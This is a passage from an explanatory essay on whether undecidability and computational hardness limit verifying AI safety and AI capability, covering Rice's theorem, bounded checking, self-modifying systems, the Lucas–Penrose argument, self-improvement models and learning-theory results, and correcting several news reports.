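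One approach is to restrict the language in which programs are written. Some operating systems let users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the system. A verifier for one language used for this, eBPF, admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. To see how many safe programs a restriction can reject, Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple type and admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. It never admitted an unsafe machine. A better rule would reject fewer safe machines, so these figures reflect the crudeness of the rule rather than a limit set by undecidability.

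A checker that may answer "unknown" can be right whenever it does give a verdict, but somebody must decide what to do with the remaining programs. Blocking them all loses some that are useful and safe, while running them all gives up the guarantee. But the gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. If the programs it must admit have a simple, recognisable form, making such a list can be easy.

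**Limiting the running time** makes verification possible. If no program may run for more than T steps, a checker can decide whether a program does X by running it for T steps in a sandbox, where its actions have no outside effect. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example, charges for every step of a computation, so every computation has to end. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on some programs, where it needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T. The proof assumes that programs can imitate one another efficiently, and it adds a time limit to the diagonal argument, as Hartmanis and Stearns did in 1965. A related theorem is that a checker that is always right about programs that use m bits of memory must itself use nearly m bits or more. So the company that claimed its AI was right about every program on a one-gigabyte computer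 would need an AI with at least about a gigabyte of working memory.

An operator can also monitor the program and block X when the program attempts it, without having to predict the attempt. This works only if the monitor recognises X and can stop it in time, which is realistic when X is deleting a file but much less so when X is misleading a reader.

How many unsafe programs a faster check misses depends on how often ordinary programs are hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% did the forbidden thing. A test that watched only the first 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. A test that watched 64 steps missed two programs in the whole sample, and one that watched 128 missed none. For rules of the form "never do X", the hard programs therefore seem to be ones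 that somebody constructs rather than typical ones.

Longer tests didn't help with the rule about secrets. Tests of every length wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. Pérez-Acle examined the rejected programs from two of the longer tests. Every one published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other.

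We can infer little about AI from these figures. The programs were tiny and their instructions random, whereas an AI writes code for a purpose. Pérez-Acle also left out the programs whose correct verdict was unknown, and the hardest cases would be among them. The experiment supports CSER's view that ordinary programs are usually easy to judge, but it can't show how often a capable AI would write one that is hard to judge.

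### AI that must halt and AI that rewrites itself

If the trouble comes from programs that may run forever, developers could build only AIs that always halt. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given non-trivial standard of alignment. A model is aligned in this sense if its outputs are acceptable given its inputs. But an algorithm can list AIs that are provably aligned because of how they are constructed, and the paper proposes building AIs of this kind and requiring them to halt.

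Knowing that an AI always halts isn't enough to make it verifiable. Consider a program that runs p for n steps on input n, and does X if p has halted by then. It always stops, but it avoids X on every input only if p never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every p. The number of possible inputs has to be finite too, and Pérez-Acle describes Melo and colleagues as studying systems with inputs of fixed length. A checker could then in principle run the AI on every input, but in practice there are far too many. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens each. A proof about how the system works could cover them all without trying each one, so the more useful part of the proposal is to design the AI so that such a proof is possible.

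Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such restrictions can't make AGI (AI with general abilities like a human's) verifiable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although this may take an impractical amount of computation, but objects that a guarantee has to cover every finite system the AI might become. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But a developer doesn't need to decide every such statement. It would be enough to prove one statement about every finite version of one design, and the theorem allows many such statements to have proofs.

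The paper's main new result is about AIs that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and considers rules that sometimes turn a safe program into an unsafe one. For these rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will leave its safety status the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status after the next change is a non-trivial property of what a program computes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify that an AI will stay safe unless what it computes has stopped changing, and that an AI fixed in this way would no longer be general.

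The conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Let "safe" mean "answers every question with a number". Suppose that each program changes according to its answer to question 0:

- If the answer is even, the successor adds 2 to all the program's answers.
- If the answer is odd, the successor never answers anything.
- If the program never answers question 0, neither does the successor answer anything.

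This rule meets all the paper's conditions. If we start with the program that answers 0 to every question, its successors answer 2, then 4, then 6 and so on. Each can be proved safe in one line, even though what they compute never stops changing. We can also predict whether any safe program will stay safe after its next change by checking whether its answer to question 0 is even. The undecidability comes only from programs we don't already know to be safe.

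A real AI would be vastly harder to analyse than these programs, but the example shows that general undecidability doesn't rule out a lasting guarantee for a particular system. A developer could also let an AI adopt a new version of itself only if there is a proof that the version is safe and will apply the same requirement to its own successors. The AI would then have to reject improvements that it couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorems don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

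The paper also argues that using one AGI to supervise another only moves the problem to the supervisor, which would itself need supervising. This objection is fair if nobody has reason to trust the supervisor. But a supervisor that must provide proofs needs much less trust, because a small, simple program can check them, as Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026.

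### The study behind the headlines

On 4 October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). The article attributes the finding to a study in the journal Transactions of the American Mathematical Society, but gives no title or authors. The only theorem it mentions is Rice's, which it dates to 1953. Rice's paper appeared in that journal the same year, according to the reference list of Alfonseca and colleagues. The "study" is therefore almost certainly Rice's paper, which is about the theory of computable sets, not AI.

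*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) can't be the source, despite its title, because it came out too late, on 19 October. It proves that an AI that gives public advice faces a trade-off, because attackers can read the advice meant to help defenders. This result isn't about undecidability.

The news report is fairly accurate in saying that, by Rice's theorem, no program can analyse arbitrary code and guarantee its behaviour. It then concludes that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely, which again treats a limit on analysing every program as a limit on analysing one. The headline goes further, from proving that an AI is safe to creating a safe one, although a program can be safe even if nobody can prove it.

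The report's other argument is that some checks would take too long. Its example is the travelling salesman problem with 30 cities, which it says would take 8.4 quadrillion years to solve by trying every route. That figure assumes about a billion routes a second. A method published in 1962 needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so at a billion steps a second it would solve the same problem in about 16 minutes. The report's figure therefore reflects how slow one bad method is, although the time the 1962 method needs also grows exponentially.

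A similar, earlier article, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 7 September 2026), states that nobody can create an AI that fully verifies another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour in all conditions. This follows from Rice's theorem if the verifier must work for every AI, but not if it only has to work for one particular AI.

The theorem does refute some claims that companies might make. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) suggests asking students which claims about present-day systems would, taken literally, require deciding a non-trivial property of arbitrary programs. A company makes such a claim if it says its tool finds every security flaw in any code, with no false alarms. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a company's own AI never sends data to an outside address, but a customer offered one should ask to see it and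 check exactly what it covers.

Specifying what an AI should do is a separate difficulty from undecidability. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible", 2026) reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that perfect alignment is unattainable because it is extremely hard to turn what people want into a precise mathematical goal. This is a judgement about people and their goals, not a theorem about programs. If Russell is right, even a checker that could decide every property of every program would not solve the problem, because nobody could specify exactly which property to check.

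## Does computational hardness limit how capable AI can become?

People also cite unsolvable and intractable problems as reasons that AI will never become much more capable than humans. The simplest version of the argument relies on the halting problem.

### The halting problem as a ceiling

The September 2026 article *Межа суперінтелекту* draws on a piece in the science magazine Futura about why AI "will never surpass us". The article argues that the halting theorem refutes the "technological singularity", which it describes as the belief that self-teaching machines will eventually solve every problem.

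The theorem rules out a machine that solves every problem. But an AI could surpass people without being such a machine, unless people can solve the halting problem themselves. Nobody has yet been able to prove whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts. Alvy (2025), in *El nuevo horizonte de la complejidad computacional*, quotes Aaronson comparing the situation to the joke about two explorers running from a bear, in which each explorer only has to outrun the other. Likewise, AI only has to do better than us, which doesn't require overcoming fundamental limits.

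The argument therefore also needs the premise that people escape the limit. Mind Matters (2021), a site about natural and artificial intelligence, concedes that people can't settle every case. But it points out that programmers routinely write complex programs that have to halt, although it is very hard to prove formally that even simple ones halt. It infers that people have an ability nobody has managed to turn into an algorithm. Ewert (2024), in *Programmer: How We Know Computers Won't Surpass the Human Mind*, argues that any halting detector we can devise is weaker than the ones in our own minds.

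Programmers have an advantage with their own code because they write it in forms they can follow, such as a loop that counts down to zero, but they still release programs that hang. The language models of 2025 also judged whether programs terminate nearly as well as the best specialised tool, although nobody had programmed them with rules for it.

Ewert's claim has a better basis if it is about detectors we know to be reliable. Suppose we know that a detector never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none. Then it can never give an answer about D, the contrary program built around it, so D never halts. We know this even though the detector can't output that answer. A well-known argument against machine minds has the same structure.

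### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas published the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. One version runs:

1. Suppose that a person's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a program. Then some program F lists exactly the statements about numbers that the person could ever establish, including those of ordinary arithmetic.
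2. Build a machine that searches F's list for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. It runs for ever exactly when F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if F is consistent, the statement "this machine never halts" is not on F's list.
4. The person can see that their own reasoning is consistent, and therefore that the machine never halts.
5. The person has now established a statement that is missing from the list, which contradicts step 1. So no program is equivalent to the person's reasoning.

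The trouble is in step 4. Both the person and F can easily prove that if F is consistent, the machine never halts. But to conclude that the machine never halts, which F cannot prove, the person must know that F is consistent, as Hilary Putnam objected in 1960. People are often wrong about whether a system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his system until 1902, when Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

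The person would also have to recognise F as a description of their own reasoning. If the brain is equivalent to a program, that program might contain trillions of numbers, and nobody could tell by reading them whether it was consistent. Someone who trusts their own reasoning but doesn't know which program it matches can't identify the machine in step 2.

Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and the argument concerns only what they would accept beyond doubt. He also gave a second version of the argument, about a person who knows that their reasoning is sound and supposes that F describes it. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines. If so, the contradiction is not evidence that we aren't machines.

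An AI could also take step 4. It could accept F's consistency as a new axiom, prove that the machine never halts, and then do the same for the enlarged system. Turing wrote in 1950 that a person might be cleverer than any given machine, but that other machines might be cleverer still.

In *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, Harper (2026) asks what Gödel's theorem means for an AI boom based largely on the assumption that intelligence is a matter of scale. The theorem limits what any one set of axioms can prove, not how much better a larger model can become at writing software or diagnosing disease.

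### Gödel's disjunction and hypercomputing minds

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine at mathematics, or it can never solve some problems about whole-number equations, or possibly both.

Suppose that a program lists every statement of arithmetic that people could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem, some true statement is missing from the list. Its negation is false, so it is missing too, and people can never settle the statement. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he claimed to have established only that either it does or there are arithmetic problems people can never solve.

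Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, goes further and argues that human minds hypercompute. Mathematicians reason about non-computable functions using formal schemes that, according to Bringsjord, ordinary machines can't represent directly. Bringsjord also cites Descartes's prediction, which still stood in 2009, that no machine would ever use speech as people do or cope with all the events of life as human reason does. A 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues argued for the same conclusion from the Busy Beaver function, assuming that people who have found one of its values will eventually be able to find the next.

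This evidence is weak. Reasoning about a function is different from computing it. A proof about halting oracles is a finite text, and Lean can check it on an ordinary chip. Programs now hold conversations on almost any subject, so Descartes was wrong that machines could not. People have found only five values of the Busy Beaver function, the fifth with a great deal of help from computers, and a table of five numbers is computable. To determine BB(215), people would need axioms beyond ZFC and a reason to trust them.

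Even if Bringsjord were right, AI might still catch up with humans. Unless the mind is non-physical, a hypercomputing brain would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, and engineers could try to build a device that used the same process. Siegelmann's real-weight networks are an obvious candidate model of such a brain, but noise removes their extra computational power.

Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, doubt that the question of whether machines can emulate human abilities is well defined. They may be right about human ability in general, but we can still compare people and machines on particular tasks.

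### Does each improvement get harder?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a different argument in two blog posts, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes and criticises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so quickly with their size. He argued that designing minds is probably similar, so an AI that improved itself would gain less from each round. He calculated that if the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

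The 70% is √2 divided by 2, and it doesn't fit the story. By the same formula, the team could only have built an AI as intelligent as itself. A model in Naam's second post avoids this by assuming that designers of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, where "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research. Suppose that the work a designer can do is proportional to its intelligence I, and that building an AI of intelligence J takes work proportional to J². Then

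J = 2√I

Successive generations have intelligence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4 but never reaching it. If the work grows exponentially, as eᴶ, the formula becomes J = 2 + ln I, and the limit is about 3.15.

These limits exist because every generation gets the same amount of computing. Naam acknowledges that the model leaves out new hardware. If each generation has twice as much computing as the one before, the first sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and grows without limit. Even in the exponential version, intelligence keeps rising, eventually by about 0.7 per generation. So whether self-improvement stalls depends on how quickly the work grows compared with the resources an AI can obtain. No theorem in complexity theory settles this, because nobody has defined "design a better mind" as a problem with instances of size n.

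Where the improvement stops also matters. Gwern notes that intelligence can have enormous consequences without growing forever. An AI with four times the research ability of its designers might be very powerful or only slightly useful, depending on what a unit of "intelligence" can do.

### What a thousandfold gain buys

Gwern also reconstructs a broader version of the argument. In this version, most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best AI can solve only slightly larger cases than people can. Solving those cases brings slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

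The arithmetic behind the first step is correct for some problems. A machine that tries 10¹⁸ settings a second can get through every setting of 76 variables in a day. A machine a thousand times faster can manage 86, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, if a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold gain in speed adds only about ten to the n a machine can handle in the same time. If trying every setting is the only method, the faster machine still can't help with a formula of 200 variables. But it can finish one with 85 variables within a day, while the slower machine would need more than a year.

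Extra speed helps more when the work grows more slowly with the input size, n. A thousandfold increase in speed lets a method that takes n² steps handle inputs about 32 times as large, and one that takes n³ steps handle inputs ten times as large. That increase doesn't necessarily require a thousand times as many computers. Better code or specialised chips can make a program many times faster without changing its complexity class, because complexity classes ignore constant factors.

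In a contest, a small advantage may be enough. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

Programs win at chess and Go by finding better moves than their opponents, which doesn't require perfect moves. Generalised chess is provably outside P, yet if every game had a winner, Komodo would win 94% of the games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that hard mathematical problems would always leave work for people, but in the same passage he named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes.

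People can also avoid having to solve a hard problem exactly by accepting an approximate answer or changing the task. By 2007, researchers had found a travelling salesman's tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour. A warehouse can put barcodes on the floor so that its robots can always track their position. Spies who can't break a cipher can steal the key.

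Gwern says that any one of these objections destroys the argument. That is true if the argument is meant to prove that AI can have only small effects, but the objections don't show that AI will improve quickly. For example, Gwern notes that humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and have been to the moon. The comparison shows that an increase can have huge consequences despite diminishing returns, but it is little evidence about what another 113-fold increase would do.

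### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A third argument comes with a theorem. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

- She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors.
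- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- Some program within her memory limit does behave like a person.

Her task is to find a program A that does slightly better than chance. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ for those that are human-like in situation s. For a randomly chosen situation, A must satisfy

Probability that A's behaviour is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

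Here |B| is the number of behaviours in B, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if two of eight behaviours are human-like, A has to be right slightly more than 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

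The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit to predict. Either some small, fast program predicts the bit perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved results in 2022 that make this intractable, on standard assumptions about NP. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on the examples, test the resulting program on new ones, and answer "perfect" if it beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so on the same assumptions she has no such method.

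Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like until someone tests them carefully. They conclude the same about capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The proof requires a learning method to work for every source of examples that a fast program could generate. Some of these sources are practically impossible to learn from, such as one whose answers come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is highly structured. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every source, which leaves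 open whether a fast method could learn from human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would make learning to label photographs intractable, since nothing in the mathematics changes if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs". Yet neural networks learned to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, years ago. The argument would also make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which only requires averaging the pixels.

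People can carry out some algorithms whose output is very hard to learn from examples, and one could try to use this fact to repair the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people do this on paper, and that the learning task may become much easier if the data include their written steps. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that isn't what people mean by human-level intelligence. A learning method can also start with a bias that suits its data, as the networks that succeeded on ImageNet did.

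Children are another reason for doubt. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then children's brains learn human behaviour within about 20 years. Those brains start with biases that evolution took a very long time to produce. Engineers might never find equally good ones, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't.

Developments since 2024 count against the broader conclusion. Language models choose among perhaps 100,000 tokens at each step and predict what a person wrote next far more often than chance, which is all the theorem's standard requires. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their result concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, so success at any particular size doesn't refute it. For the same reason, the result can't rule out success in situations of the size people actually deal with. AI's contributions to the Riemann hypothesis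 and 3SUM are also hard to reconcile with the idea that its problem-solving is only a decoy, though they don't show that it thinks as people do.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 weakens the claim in another way. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from NP-hardness that scaling up would take "astronomical" resources. But NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P differs from NP. It doesn't imply any particular rate of growth. The known 3-SAT algorithms are still slow, so the refutation affects this inference more than it affects AI development.

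Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Engineers who expect machine learning to produce it are relying on past results and guesses about the structure of human behaviour.

### The study behind the July 2026 reports

On 15 July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?") that scientists had proved AI will never solve some tasks, however much data it gets. The study, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), appeared in Nature Communications in 2026. It doesn't rely on the halting problem or NP-hardness.

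Colbrook and colleagues study systems that change in steps, with an unknown rule F that turns each state into the next. An algorithm sees pairs of states, one before a step and one after. From these it has to work out the system's basic patterns of oscillation, growth and decay. Each pattern is a measurement φ that changes by a constant factor λ at every step, at least approximately:

φ(xₙ) ≈ λⁿ φ(x₀)

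Here xₙ is the state after n steps. If λ is 0.99, the pattern fades by 1% per step. λ can also be a complex number, which describes a repeating cycle such as the seasons.

For certain broad classes of system, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge on the right set of factors for every system in the class, even with unlimited perfect data. The proof alters a system in ways that fit the data but cause the algorithm to fail. One difficulty is that the algorithm can't determine when it has enough data. Neither a faster computer nor one that calculates with exact real numbers would help.

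Colbrook and colleagues showed that no algorithm that uses randomness can have more than a 50% chance of converging on the right factors for every system in the class. Such an algorithm may do much better on a particular system, and they acknowledge that one can sometimes design an algorithm for a single known system. SecurityLab misdescribed the limit when it reported that in extreme cases an algorithm can be right only about half the time, as did the University of Cambridge's announcement when it described the best possible result as "50/50".

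They also prove that if the system preserves volume, as an idealised frictionless one does, and we know a limit on how far one step can separate nearby states, then a single learning algorithm converges and gives error bounds. Without such knowledge, learning may still be possible in stages, for example by letting the amount of data grow without limit before increasing the number of measurements. The number of stages needed ranks problems in a way that resembles the arithmetical hierarchy.

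In a practical test using satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021, Colbrook and colleagues' machine-learning method predicted which areas would be open water more accurately than IceNet, a leading neural network, for forecasts more than a month ahead. Their method trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet needed more than a day on a graphics processor. The study is therefore a guide to the information an algorithm needs about a system before anyone can trust its results. In 2022, the University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* reported earlier work with a similar conclusion, that no AI algorithm can exist for certain problems.

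Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why chatbots drift into error over long answers. SecurityLab rightly notes that this is only an analogy and that the study doesn't prove a shared mechanism.

### Where hardness does set limits

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so long-range prediction is hard for any forecaster. If errors double every two days, measuring the present state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about 20 days, for the same reason that a thousandfold gain in speed adds only ten variables. The gain is smaller for real weather, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A more intelligent AI might make better use of the measurements, but it couldn't recover details that nobody had measured.

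Even so, an AI might not need the forecast. Gwern quotes a paraphrase of mathematician John von Neumann's hope that we would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A pilot can keep an unstable aircraft level by correcting each small deviation, without knowing where it would have drifted in an hour. This kind of control requires a way to act on the system quickly enough, which nobody has for the weather.

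Exact optimisation is also likely to remain infeasible for large problems without helpful structure, unless P equals NP. An AI planning deliveries might never find the best route, or might find it and be unable to prove that no better one exists. But if its route is 1% longer than the best and a competitor's is 3% longer, the company using the AI has the advantage. To work out how capable an AI could become at such a task, we would need to know how its performance improves with computing and data and how much each improvement is worth, neither of which we can learn from the task's complexity class.
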